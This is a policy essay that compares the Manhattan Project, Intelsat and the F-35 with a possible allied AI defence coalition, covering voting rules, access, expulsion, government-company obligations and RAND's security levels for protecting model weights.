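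A government could use the same arrangement for the part of AI defence that has no customers. It would own a secure data centre and everything produced inside, while a company's engineers retrained models there to study the worst things an enemy might do. If the company withdrew, the government would keep the data, tests and dangerous models. It would still need to keep getting new frontier models from outside, and the Sandia example doesn't show how to do that.

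### How much say did Britain have?

British scientists had worked on a bomb since early in the war, but by the beginning of 1943 the Americans were telling them much less than before. The US State Department's *List of papers* includes a message from that April in which Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, was still asking when the Americans would reply to British questions about this. President Roosevelt and Winston Churchill settled the dispute when they met in Quebec in August.

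In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), which is barely two pages long, Britain and the United States promised never to use the bomb against each other, not to use it against anyone else "without each other's consent", and not to tell third parties about it unless both agreed. Churchill gave up any claim to commercial benefits after the war beyond what the US president considered fair. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and one Canadian would agree the programme of work and allocate scarce materials.

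Despite the promise of "full and effective collaboration", the rules restricted what information the countries shared. Scientists working on the same problem could exchange everything, but knowledge about designing and running large plants would pass between the countries only under special arrangements that the committee approved. Britain therefore had the weakest claim to the knowledge it would most need to make plutonium itself.

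Belfield uses the Manhattan Project as an example of an extreme national project, writing that "no decision-making or access was given to allies", but acknowledges in a footnote that Britain and Canada participated to a limited extent, mainly by handing over research and scientists. Taken literally, the quoted statement is wrong, because Britain had seats on the committee and a right to refuse consent, and British scientists worked at Los Alamos.

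Britain also formally used its right to consent. At the Pentagon on 4 July 1945, Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson told the Combined Policy Committee (1945) that the British government agreed to using the bomb against Japan, and the committee recorded both governments' agreement. This consent covered any number of bombs and targets, so Britain had approved the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki a month before they happened.

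It is harder to say whether Britain had any real influence. *What's the context* (2015), by UK government historians, says that the Americans made the decisions in the detailed planning and that the British did not know all the details. The official histories of the 1950s and 1960s go further and treat Britain's consent as a formality, since Britain was too weak to object and hoped that agreeing would preserve the partnership after the war.

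*Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans, 2009) argues that this account leaves out what happened in London. Churchill's three closest advisers on the bomb all had doubts about using it without more diplomacy first. One of them, Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington, went to the US Secretary of War on his own initiative to suggest giving Japan 48 hours' warning. Churchill discouraged such discussion and refused to tell the full cabinet or the military chiefs about the project. When an adviser asked him to inform more people, he wrote "What can they do about it?" in the margin.

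Clement Attlee, Churchill's wartime deputy, knew nothing about the bomb when he succeeded him as prime minister less than two weeks before Hiroshima. In a Commons debate recorded in Hansard (1954), Herbert Morrison, another member of the wartime government, said the Cabinet Office had confirmed that the War Cabinet never heard of the 1943 agreement. Churchill suggested that the reference to it might have been left out of a telegram because of the subject's secrecy.

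Belfield is therefore right about who ran the project but wrong about the formal position, because Britain had a veto over the most important decision. One man decided not to use it. Nobody can know whether the Americans would have accepted a refusal, but the episode weakens the hope, which Belfield shares, that allies will restrain a dangerous project. They can do so only if enough people in the allied government know about the work to object to it, and if that government will risk losing future favours.

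### The civilian commission and the break with Britain

In November 1945 Truman, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister signed a memorandum that called for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. They soon disagreed about what the phrase meant. Britain had decided to build its own plutonium reactors and wanted American help. Truman replied that he had promised to share basic science and had never understood the words to cover the design and operation of plants.

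*Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, gives two American reasons for holding back. Britain would be badly exposed in another war, so a plutonium plant there might be a risk. A new agreement would also have to be publicly registered at the United Nations, where the Americans were trying to negotiate international control of atomic weapons. The talks in the Combined Policy Committee collapsed in the spring of 1946.

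That August, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which put atomic energy under civilian control. Congress had also considered a bill that would have left the armed forces with more influence, but many atomic scientists campaigned against it. At the start of 1947, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), made up of five civilians appointed by the president with the Senate's approval, took over the army's plants and laboratories. The government kept ownership of the plants and of the material that could fuel a bomb.

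The same act stopped the commissioners from sharing most of what they now controlled. It created a class of secrets called "restricted data" and set severe penalties for disclosing them. It also barred exchanges with other countries, including Britain, on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards were working. Arneson later called the act the "inhibiting factor" in American cooperation with the British.

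The wartime coalition operated under a general and ended under a civilian commission. This is the clearest evidence in the bomb's history against the idea that civilian leadership brings a coalition. Zelikow and colleagues suggest more cautiously that civilian leadership may help to sustain one, and the 1946 act does not disprove this. But the people who fought for civilian control of the atom were mostly concerned with who should hold power inside the United States, so they could win that fight completely and still leave Britain with nothing.

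Civilian control did not cause the break either. The committee's talks had failed months before Truman signed the act. Few members of Congress knew about the Quebec Agreement. The news that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist in Canada, had spied for the Soviet Union also made Congress more anxious about secrets. Congress would probably have passed similar restrictions even if the commission had been military.

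The Americans resumed negotiations because they needed uranium. Since July 1946 the two countries had split new ore equally, although the American programme was much larger. Britain was accumulating ore it could not yet use while the United States ran short. In January 1948 the governments replaced the Quebec Agreement with a new arrangement, the *modus vivendi*. The United States got most of the ore, and Britain got information in nine agreed areas but lost its right to be asked before the Americans used the bomb.

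| Period | Who led the American programme | What Britain had |
|---|---|---|
| 1943–1945 | The army | Seats on a joint committee, a right of consent, and scientists at Los Alamos |
| 1947 | The civilian AEC | Half the new uranium ore but very little information |
| 1948–1954 | The civilian AEC | Information in nine areas, within the limits of the 1946 act |
| From 1958 | The civilian AEC | Secret information on the design of weapons |

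### How sharing returned, and where it stopped

Congress partly reopened the system in 1954 with a new Atomic Energy Act. The government could now give allies some information for defence planning and training, such as what a weapon could do, but not how to design one. The act also allowed cooperation on civilian nuclear power and let private companies own reactors.

Britain had meanwhile built its own weapons, testing an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. That same year, the Soviet Union alarmed Washington by launching the first satellite. In 1958 Congress allowed deeper cooperation with any ally that had made "substantial progress" on atomic weapons by itself, and only Britain clearly qualified. The US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement, signed that July, let the two governments exchange secret weapons designs and allowed Britain to buy a submarine reactor.

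The AEC was a civilian body throughout, so civilian control explains neither why the United States excluded Britain nor why it later resumed cooperation. Britain's own progress explains much more. By 1958 the Americans could no longer keep the basic secret of the bomb from Britain, and they could learn something from its scientists.

Awkwardly, that rule let an ally earn American help by first building a bomb without it. Zelikow and colleagues note that the hardest questions about sharing beyond Britain concerned France and West Germany. President Eisenhower moved towards wider nuclear sharing, but the Kennedy administration eventually retreated from it. Kennedy still agreed to sell Polaris missiles to Britain in 1962, but his administration worried about more countries acquiring their own nuclear forces.

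The American decisions, together with choices by West Germany and Japan, led to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. Countries that had already tested a nuclear weapon could keep their weapons but promised not to pass any to other countries. The remaining members promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections of their civilian nuclear work.

An AI coalition would avoid the mistake of 1958 if it admitted allies for their skill at testing models, rather than requiring them to build a frontier model first. That requirement would encourage more countries to join the race to build one.

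### Klaus Fuchs

The best argument for keeping allies out is the case of Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who fled to Britain from the Nazis, joined the British bomb project and became a British citizen. He began passing secrets to Soviet intelligence in 1941. At the end of 1943 he went to the United States with a group of British scientists, and in 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, where he worked on the plutonium bomb. American officials had relied on Britain's vetting of him.

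Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of that bomb. In August 1949 the Soviets tested a close copy, sooner than most American officials had expected. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, while American and British negotiators were discussing a fuller partnership, and his arrest ended any hope of one for several years.

His case shows that a country that admits an ally's scientists also inherits any mistakes the ally made in vetting them. A clearance may be less reliable than it looks if officials in the host country never examine how the other government reached its decision. The same risk applies to AI defence, where Britain would vet its own evaluators before they worked on American secrets.

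A purely American project would also have been vulnerable to Soviet spying. Belfield calls Fuchs perhaps the project's most important spy, but also lists several Americans who spied for the Soviet Union, including the Rosenbergs and the Greenglasses. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at Los Alamos, independently described the plutonium bomb to Soviet agents. Without Fuchs, the Soviet Union would have had less information and less confidence in it, but still had a source inside the laboratory.

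Excluding Britain in 1943 would have kept Fuchs away from Los Alamos, but it would not have stopped him from reporting on British research. The Americans would also have lost the work of the other British scientists. A fair estimate of the risk from allies has to weigh the secrets visitors might steal against the work they do. Even Fuchs's case is not simple, because he contributed to the bomb himself.

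Governments decided to stop sharing for reasons other than Fuchs's spying. Congress did not know about him when it passed the 1946 act. His exposure later made the decision much harder to reverse.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The US government commissioned the plutonium programme and owned its results. DuPont learned what the project was for only in the autumn of 1942, a few weeks before it agreed to build Hanford. In AI, by contrast, companies made the technology first, and governments are now asking to see it. Zelikow and colleagues put this difference first among their reasons for distrusting comparisons with earlier arms control.

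Ownership also affects the terms a company might accept. DuPont could hand over every atomic patent and go back to selling nylon and paint, but an AI company that handed over its models would be giving away its main product. The company might accept DuPont's terms for a harmful model built specially for the government, but not for the commercial model on which that model was based.

The bomb also had no commercial market. DuPont didn't try to turn the enormous heat from Hanford's reactors into electricity because the war left no time. The government was the only customer and could keep all the work secret. A security rule that would have cost DuPont nothing in 1943 could drive away an AI company's customers and reduce the income that pays for its next model.

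The other large difference is the material that a bomb requires. Each Hanford reactor needed about 200 tons of uranium and 1,500 tons of graphite, and the plant sat on a site the government had cleared of people. Even with Fuchs's information, the Soviet Union had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium before it had a bomb. Someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough computers to run the model. One successful spy could therefore do more immediate damage in AI than Fuchs did at Los Alamos.

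Belfield finds the nuclear comparison more appealing because of the hardware. Many steps in the supply chain for advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the sensitive nuclear goods under export control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. In that respect, AI might be easier to control than nuclear technology. But this advantage applies mostly to training new frontier models, which takes vast numbers of chips. Running a stolen or freely published model takes far fewer, so control over chips gives much less protection against it.

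Zelikow and colleagues also have political reasons for caution. They think it is too early to divide the world into AI "haves" and "have nots", as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did with nuclear weapons, because the supposed "haves" have not settled their own principles or institutions. They also think the nuclear agreements have a mixed record and took a long time to build. The United States and the Soviet Union needed eighteen years to reach their first, the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, and only did so after the most dangerous confrontation had passed.

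## How have allies shared control of a joint venture?

Britain's rights over the atomic bomb rested on a two-page agreement that its War Cabinet never saw. Later joint ventures between the United States and its allies had much more detailed rules. Intelsat, a civilian organisation founded in 1964, owned and ran the first global network of communications satellites. The US Defense Department developed the F-35 fighter aircraft with eight allies. In both ventures the United States had most of the technology and paid most of the costs, as it probably would in an AI coalition.

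### Why the United States shared its satellites

The United States decided on a shared satellite system before any ally asked for one, even though it did not need a partner to build the satellites. In early 1964 it was the only country that had launched any, and the Europeans were years away from launching one on their own rockets, according to *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, a US State Department collection of documents from the time.

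Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Rose Hadshar, traces this decision to the space race. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first man in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win. They recommended a Moon landing and a global satellite system. American officials also wanted poorer countries to get their television and telephone calls through a US-led network, but imposing the system on everyone would have been poor propaganda.

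They also disliked the likely alternative, a network of medium-altitude satellites that AT&T wanted to build for itself. These satellites would have moved across the sky, so the system would have needed more of them and much more expensive ground stations. AT&T handled almost all international calls from the United States, but most of the traffic was between America and Europe, and the company had little commercial reason to serve anyone else.

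The United States needed other countries' consent for satellites even though it had a monopoly on the technology. An international body in which each country had one vote allocated radio frequencies, and the system needed ground stations on foreign soil. An AI defence project has no equivalent of ground stations, because American officials can test an American model without anyone's permission. Forethought argues that the United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites, but its reasons, like Belfield's, mostly concern building AI.

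The negotiations also give some evidence on whether a military role drives partners away. In early 1964 the Pentagon was discussing a deal to use about half of the planned system. A British official told the Americans that the European governments considered this a "political non-starter", and Sweden and Austria reportedly said they could not take part in such a system. President Johnson's telecommunications adviser warned that the deal would make American talk of a peaceful global network look hypocritical. In the end the armed forces built separate satellites. But Sweden and Austria were neutral, and the American who reported their refusal also wrote that the Europeans in general had not reacted strongly. The episode suggests that a military role drives away a coalition's neutral members first.

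### A private company as manager

American officials disagreed about who should own the US share. The Defense Department preferred a private company because it thought that would be quicker. The State Department wanted public ownership because it would look better abroad, and the Justice Department feared a monopoly. Congress compromised in the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962*, which authorised a profit-making company that was not part of the government. The company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), was created on 1 February 1963, according to COMSAT (1978).

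The act tried to stop any one interest from controlling the company:

- The president appointed three of the fifteen directors, with the Senate's consent.
- Telephone and telegraph companies that held shares elected six, but none of these companies could vote for more than three candidates.
- The other shareholders elected the remaining six.
- The telephone and telegraph companies could own up to half of the shares, and no other shareholder could own more than a tenth.
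- Every director and officer had to be an American citizen.

The president also supervised COMSAT's dealings with foreign governments, and the Federal Communications Commission, a civilian regulator, approved its technical plans and its later share issues. NASA launched COMSAT's satellites for a fee. In June 1964 COMSAT raised $200 million by selling shares to the public.

COMSAT was then both the American member of Intelsat, with the American votes, and the manager that designed, bought and operated the satellites for everyone. The members limited this conflict of interest by requiring their committee to approve every contract above $500,000. An AI company that built a coalition's models and cast its country's votes would have the same conflict.

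### How the votes worked in 1964

COMSAT preferred to negotiate with one country at a time, but the Europeans insisted on negotiating together. In August 1964 the governments signed an interim agreement. Each member's share determined how much it paid and how many votes it had. The negotiators based the shares on forecasts of international telephone traffic, which favoured the United States.

The treaty text in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives the United States a 61.0% share, and the nineteen shares in its annex add up to exactly 100% with that figure. Forethought gives the American share as 60.1%, probably because two digits were swapped. It also says that newcomers could take up to 17% of the total, with everyone else's share shrinking in proportion, and that the American share could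 never fall below 50.5%. That is consistent with a starting share of 61.0%, which would shrink to 50.6% (61.0 × 0.83), but 60.1% would shrink to 49.9% and lose the United States its majority.

| Member | Share of votes and costs |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0% |
| Fifteen European members | 30.5% |
| Canada | 3.75% |
| Australia | 2.75% |
| Japan | 2.0% |

The largest European shares were Britain's 8.4% and the 6.1% each of France and West Germany. Members tried to agree unanimously. If they failed, the rules worked like this:

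1. **Ordinary decisions needed a simple majority.** The United States could make them alone.
2. **Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5 points more than the largest member's vote.** They included the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts. The total required was 61 + 12.5 = 73.5.
3. **Some European support was therefore necessary.** If Canada, Australia and Japan all sided with the United States, they brought it only to 69.5.
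4. **After 60 days the margin fell to 8.5 points for some of these decisions.** The total required was then 61 + 8.5 = 69.5, which was exactly what the four non-European members had.

A united Europe could therefore delay, but not permanently block, the choice of satellites for the global system and the budgets, contracts and launches needed to set it up. To override Europe, however, the Americans needed the support of all three of their other partners. If Japan had sided with Europe, the total in favour would have been 67.5 and the proposal would have failed. Europe could block decisions indefinitely on the remaining important matters, such as the price of using the satellites.

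The United States could veto any decision, since the other members had only 39 votes between them. The European veto was weaker than it looked, because once newcomers from outside Europe held about 4.4% of the votes, the United States could in principle reach even the 12.5-point margin without any European votes. If such newcomers took the full 17%, their votes alone could supply the whole margin.

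Most of Intelsat's decisions were unanimous, according to Forethought. The voting rules could still affect those decisions, because members often compromise before a vote if they know how it would go. The arrangement also produced results quickly. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered the world in 1969, in time for people on every inhabited continent to watch the Moon landing.

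### How the American share fell

The Americans knew their strong position would not last. A State Department paper of February 1964 observed that US bargaining power "may well be at its peak" in the early years. It predicted that the Europeans would accept American management in return for promises about the permanent organisation. The interim agreement required the members to negotiate a new one, which they hoped to have in force by the start of 1970.

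Talks on the INTELSAT agreement began in February 1969. About a year later Japan and Australia suggested a compromise, which became the basis of a draft, and the members agreed on the final text in May 1971. Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), which took effect in 1973, every government had one vote in an assembly that considered general policy. A board of governors ran the satellite system, and its members' votes depended on how much each country used it. No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the other governors shared any excess equally.

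COMSAT also lost its job as manager after a transition that ended in 1979. A less obvious change was that the United States lost its veto on the board. A substantive decision could pass in either of two ways:

- At least four governors with two-thirds of the votes supported it. The United States could stop this if it had 40%, because the others would have only 60%.
- All but three of the governors supported it, however few votes they had. To stop this, the United States needed three other governors on its side.

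The United States traded long-term control for a fast start and a dominant role in early decisions. It used that role to get satellites that stayed above a fixed point on the Earth, which made ground stations simpler and suited poorer countries. The trade was good for the allies because they expected to catch up technologically.

An ally offered a similar deal on AI should be more careful, because a larger vote later may be worth little if the most important decisions come early. Forethought also points out that the United States may be less willing to make the trade if it expects its lead to grow. The 1964 agreement had no expiry date and stayed in force until a new one replaced it, so a more stubborn American government could have kept its majority by dragging out the talks.

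Intelsat's members eventually gave up intergovernmental control. *Telecommunications* (Hecker, 2005), testimony for the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes pressure from both competitors and members. Private satellite companies could compete from the 1980s, and they complained that Intelsat often paid no tax and was immune from lawsuits. In many countries, Intelsat's part-owner was also the official body that decided whether competitors could enter the market. Some members also found that decisions among governments were too slow for a competitive business. On 18 July 2001, the members transferred nearly all of Intelsat to a private company, and each received shares in proportion to its investment.

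The organisation had lasted 37 years and done what its founders wanted, so privatisation was hardly a failure. But the slowness is a warning for an AI coalition, which would have to deal with new models every few months.

### The F-35: paying for a place

The F-35 began as the Joint Strike Fighter, an American programme to replace several older aircraft with one basic design. Lockheed Martin won the main contract in 2001. Eight other countries joined its development at one of three levels, depending mainly on how much they paid.

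| Level | Partners | Approximate contribution to development |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Britain | $2 billion |
| 2 | Italy and the Netherlands | $1 billion and $800 million |
| 3 | Turkey, Canada, Australia, Norway and Denmark | $100 million to $200 million each |

Partners at a higher level had more influence on the requirements and more staff in the programme office, but the Pentagon ran the office and the partners had no published voting shares like Intelsat's. Britain got the most for its money, influencing the version that takes off from a short runway and lands vertically, which its navy wanted for its aircraft carriers.

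The partners paid only a small part of the F-35's cost. In 2012 the GAO estimated that the whole American purchase would cost about $396 billion, of which about $55 billion was for development and nearly all the rest was for buying more than 2,400 aircraft. The partners together contributed roughly $4.5 billion, less than a tenth of the development cost. Belfield, whose case for an allied AI project relies partly on such precedents, gives $400 billion as the cost of researching the F-35, which is close to the GAO's estimate for the whole purchase. In 2024 the GAO estimated that keeping the American fleet flying over its lifetime would cost another $1.58 trillion.

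The F-35 shows that allies will contribute a few billion dollars to developing a product they mean to buy, if their companies get some of the work. For the comparison with AI, this is not evidence that governments will share the cost of a $400 billion research project.

Many joint European arms projects promise each country work in proportion to what it pays. The F-35 partners had no such guarantee, and their companies had to compete on price and quality. Politics still played some part, and the partners watched closely how many contracts their companies won. BAE Systems, a British company, makes the rear fuselage of every aircraft. Canada stayed in the programme for years while undecided about buying the jet, partly so that its companies could keep bidding.

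Intelsat had a similar rule, but its committee had to choose the best equipment at the best price and could spread contracts among the members only when offers were about equal. A defensive AI coalition could use the same rule for tests and secure computers. But it would be dangerous to give a country responsibility for, say, biological testing because it was that country's turn.

#### Britain and the source code

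An F-35 depends on millions of lines of code. Whoever has the source code, the version programmers can read and change, can repair the aircraft's systems or add a new weapon without asking Lockheed Martin or the US government. Britain wanted enough access to do this, an ability its officials called "operational sovereignty".

In March 2006 Lord Drayson, the minister for defence procurement, told American senators that Britain would not buy the aircraft without the technology it needed. In May President Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair announced that Britain would be able to operate, upgrade and maintain its jets with operational sovereignty, and in December Britain signed up to the production phase. But in 2009 an American official in charge of the programme's foreign relations said that no partner, including Britain, would get the source code.

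Instead, American facilities would update the software for the partners, and allied specialists could work at a laboratory in Florida to prepare the data the jet uses to recognise threats. Britain can therefore fly its aircraft on missions it chooses, but over the years it depends on American updates and spare parts. In 2025 the Pentagon had to deny that the jets contained a "kill switch". Even without one, the United States could make a foreign fleet steadily less useful by withholding updates.

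#### Turkey's removal

Turkey planned to buy 100 F-35s, and Turkish companies made more than 900 of the parts. Turkey also bought the S-400, a Russian air defence system. The Americans feared that if Turkey operated both, Russia could learn how to detect the jet. Russia delivered the first S-400 equipment on 12 July 2019, and five days later the White House announced that it was removing Turkey from the F-35 programme.

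Turkey objected that the decision was unfair and unilateral. It had invested in the programme for well over a decade but could do little to resist. The first jets built for it never left the United States, where Turkish pilots had been training. Replacing Turkish suppliers was harder. The Pentagon expected moving the work to cost $500 million to $600 million, and it continued to accept some Turkish parts until 2022.

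### What changes when members can copy the asset?

These rules would work differently if the shared asset were an AI model made deliberately dangerous for a defensive study. The owners of a satellite or a fighter can keep it from a former partner because it is a physical object, but a model is a file, and a former partner could keep a copy.

| | Intelsat, 1964 | F-35 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Weighted by share, with extra support needed for important decisions | No published weights, and the Pentagon runs the programme |
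| Access | Use of the satellites and of inventions made for them, but not of rocket technology | The aircraft and updates, but not the source code |
| Exit | Three months' notice, and payment for existing contracts | A partner can leave, but its companies risk losing work |
| Expulsion | For failing to pay | Turkey, for buying a Russian system |

For voting, Intelsat's list of important decisions is worth copying, but not its 60-day rule, which favoured action when members could not agree. That made sense for Intelsat because the danger was that nobody would launch a satellite. If a coalition disagrees about releasing a model's weights, it should keep them secure until its members agree, because a release cannot be reversed. But a warning to hospitals or power companies should go out unless members agree within a few days to stop it.

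Both ventures separated the use of a technology from the ability to reproduce it. Intelsat's members could use inventions from its contracts royalty-free, but only for the joint satellite system. Rockets were excluded because the same technology could launch nuclear missiles. An AI coalition could do the same by keeping the model's weights on one guarded computer. But the British experience suggests that an ally will want more as it comes to depend on the technology. AISI similarly depended on early access to American models, which it briefly lost in September 2026.

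Under the 1964 agreement, leaving was mainly a financial matter. A departing member paid what it owed, the others took over its share, and the satellites stayed in orbit. But a country that left an AI coalition with a copy of the model weights could go on using and changing them. Even without a copy, it would keep what its testers had learned, as the British did when the Americans stopped sharing atomic secrets after the Second World War.

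The difference matters most for expulsion. The United States could remove Turkey because it still had the jets, but it could not have taken back a model that Turkey had already downloaded. Members of an AI coalition can therefore expel one another effectively only if the host alone has the weights. But then the others cannot restrain the host, because it can keep using the model after they leave. A coalition has to accept one of these risks unless it can find a technical way to share control of the weights.

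### MacAskill's plan for a joint AGI project

MacAskill has tried to design such a system in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The plan is for building AGI and eventually superintelligence, so it goes far beyond AI defence. It draws heavily on Intelsat, but members would agree to stop training frontier models outside the joint project.

The founders would be the Five Eyes countries, together with Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which supply important parts of the chip industry. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan to make it easier for China to join later. The project would hire one or more companies to develop the models, and would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the companies could otherwise afford.

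The United States would have 52% of the equity and votes, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Countries that stayed outside but agreed to stop frontier training would receive 10%, and other investors could buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone.

Decisions about the model's basic goals, its deployment and the release of its weights would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders. The United States would therefore need at least five of the other eight founders to agree. It would also need nearly 15 more percentage points of the vote, which could come from later investors or from the other eight founders, who together would have almost exactly that share.

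The second condition is more dependable. Companies and individuals could buy equity under the plan, but only countries could vote. If private investors bought the whole 23% and their votes lapsed, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%. It could then reach two-thirds by itself, and only the need for the founders' separate approval would limit its control.

The host could ignore voting rules, so MacAskill adds physical and mathematical safeguards. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the centres. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part. Two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights.

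This would protect a stored model much better than a promise would. It would protect a running model less well, because the computer has to use the weights to produce an answer, and the country that controls the building might be able to copy them then. A kill switch in the original data centre would not affect a copy running somewhere else. Special hardware could make copying harder, but the other founders would have to trust whoever built and inspected it. An enemy that stole enough of the kill switch controls could also stop the project.

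MacAskill offers the plan tentatively and expects many of the details to be wrong. His main reservations are that the arrangement would be very unusual, that bureaucracy could lead to bad decisions, and that a monopoly could concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. The last objection is serious because a two-thirds rule that protects Germany from the United States would not protect people in any country from nine governments that agree with each other.

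A smaller defensive coalition could adopt part of the plan without the monopoly. It could secure its few most dangerous models so that nobody could use them without several members' consent. Waiting a few hours for consent would do less harm than it would in a commercial service with millions of users.

### Bostrom's alternative: let everyone buy shares

Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, doubts that governments need a new organisation. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more ordinary companies build AGI, with shareholders all over the world. Governments, pension funds and individuals could invest, including those in rival countries such as China, perhaps with a 20% limit for any one country. The host government would regulate the company but promise not to seize it. This too is a plan for building advanced AI, with little about defending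 against it.

The argument is that people already understand property rights and company law, whereas a treaty would take years and create something untested. Private investors could pay for the work instead of governments, and rich and powerful people in many countries would have a personal reason to oppose nationalisation. Foreigners would also get some share of the profits, while a project owned by the US government would leave out the 95.8% of the world's population who live elsewhere.

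Bostrom admits that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but argues that a purely American project would be even more unequal. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, he scores such a project at about 0.96. Worldwide share ownership scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92. Both numbers are extremely high, and the second covers share ownership in general rather than who would buy into an AI company.

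Shares may also give their owners less control than they seem to. One version of the plan has classes of share with, as an illustration, 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, and might reserve the most powerful class for founders and other key people. If 1% of the shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, the holders of that 1% would control 91% of the votes.

Other objections concern governments. The host could still forbid the company to sell its best models abroad, so rival countries would have good reason to continue their own programmes. Bostrom accepts this but thinks a stake in the profits might make them race a little less hard. The host would also collect most of the company's tax. And foreign investors would have to believe the host's promise not to seize the company when it became most valuable. To make the promise more credible, the plan would place some data centres abroad and let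 a group of countries shut down the American ones if enough of them agreed. This raises the same difficulties as MacAskill's kill switches.

For AI defence, the greater weakness of shareholding is that it provides dividends and votes but not the access to unreleased models and secret findings that evaluators need. The United States already limits what foreign investors in its defence companies may see, and it is unlikely to be less strict about a model that could design pathogens. Even if Australia had owned 5% of OpenAI in June 2026, it could still have learned of the Medicare breach from an email to a public mailbox.

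## What do governments and companies owe each other?

Zelikow and colleagues describe an exchange in which governments would help AI companies with problems that only a state can solve, and the companies would accept duties that most suppliers don't have. Owning shares in a company would not get a government's testers into its laboratories. A contract might, but testers need things that a company would not normally sell, such as its best engineers' time and early access to a model that could embarrass it, so the exchange involves favours as well as money.

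### What governments can offer

A secure data centre takes years to pay for itself, but Congress normally votes money one year at a time. Zelikow and colleagues therefore want longer contracts. American law already allows some multi-year defence contracts, usually for up to five years. If Congress stops funding one, the government pays a cancellation fee. This fee would matter most for equipment with no commercial use, such as isolated computers for work on harmful models.

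Companies also want electricity and building permits. Environmental reviews have added years to large American projects, and data centres cluster in places like Virginia and Texas, where they can overload the local grid. The four authors think speeding up a few urgent defence projects is more realistic than relaxing the rules for all AI construction, and some of those projects could be in allied countries.

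Their narrower approach is sensible because evaluation uses little electricity. At the median price, AISI's 12 runs with GPT-6.2 Astra would have cost about $2,000 altogether. Training a hostile model from scratch would take far more electricity, but a company that says it needs gigawatts for defence is mostly asking for help with its commercial products.

Access to data is a more delicate favour. A government could let a company train models on classified records, or relax privacy and copyright rules for it, but the company might then learn something its rivals could not. As a safeguard, the government could keep any model trained on its data, much as the US government kept the patents under DuPont's wartime contract.

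Companies would also like to know what people can sue them for. Zelikow and colleagues suggest "safe harbours", which would let a developer that followed published guidance cite this in court as evidence that it had acted reasonably. Injury law in the United States is mostly state law, so federal guidance could influence state courts without overriding them. Copyright is federal law, and companies might want clearer rules on when they can train models on other people's work.

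A generous safe harbour would weaken the lawsuits that make companies take an evaluator's findings seriously. A government could avoid much of this problem by protecting companies from liability only for work it has ordered, such as building a harmful model in a guarded laboratory. Companies would remain liable for the products they choose to sell.

Only a government can give foreign engineers the visas they need and some staff the security clearances they need. Data centres also need protection from physical attack. They are large and easy to find, and enemies will have more reason to target them as they become more important. A company can hire guards, but it would need its government's help to defend against an attack by another country.

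Some of the help governments could give companies would take few resources. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that agencies share intelligence about hackers and lessons from running secure sites. When the intelligence is too sensitive to share, agencies can still pass on good practice. CSET also wants CAISI and the national laboratories to keep using classified data to test models for chemical and biological risks.

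### Five levels of security for model weights

Companies probably need the state most for security. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government for a report on preventing the theft of model weights. The researchers identified 38 distinct methods of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report. They then defined five levels of protection, each by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably keep out.

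| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | 100 professionals, a year, up to $10 million |
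| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 professionals, several years, up to $1 billion |

A company cannot reach SL5 just by buying better software, because a determined state might bribe an employee, tamper with a chip before delivery or use a flaw that nobody else knows about. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. Intelligence agencies know foreign spies' methods because they watch those spies and use similar methods themselves. They can also investigate an applicant's past more thoroughly than an employer can.

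Companies also have a weak incentive to pay for SL5. If a model were stolen, its developer would lose some business, but most of the harm from a biological or cyber attack that used it would fall on other people. The strictest precautions would also slow researchers and make the company's products less convenient. This is a good reason for governments to fund some of the research on SL5, provided that other developers can use the results.

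Commercial models are particularly hard to protect because customers have to reach them over the internet at all hours. RAND notes that this limits how far a company can isolate them. A harmful model built only for defensive study has no customers, so a government could keep it in one building on computers with no outside connection. A partnership could therefore aim for SL5 there first, without waiting for every commercial data centre to become equally safe.

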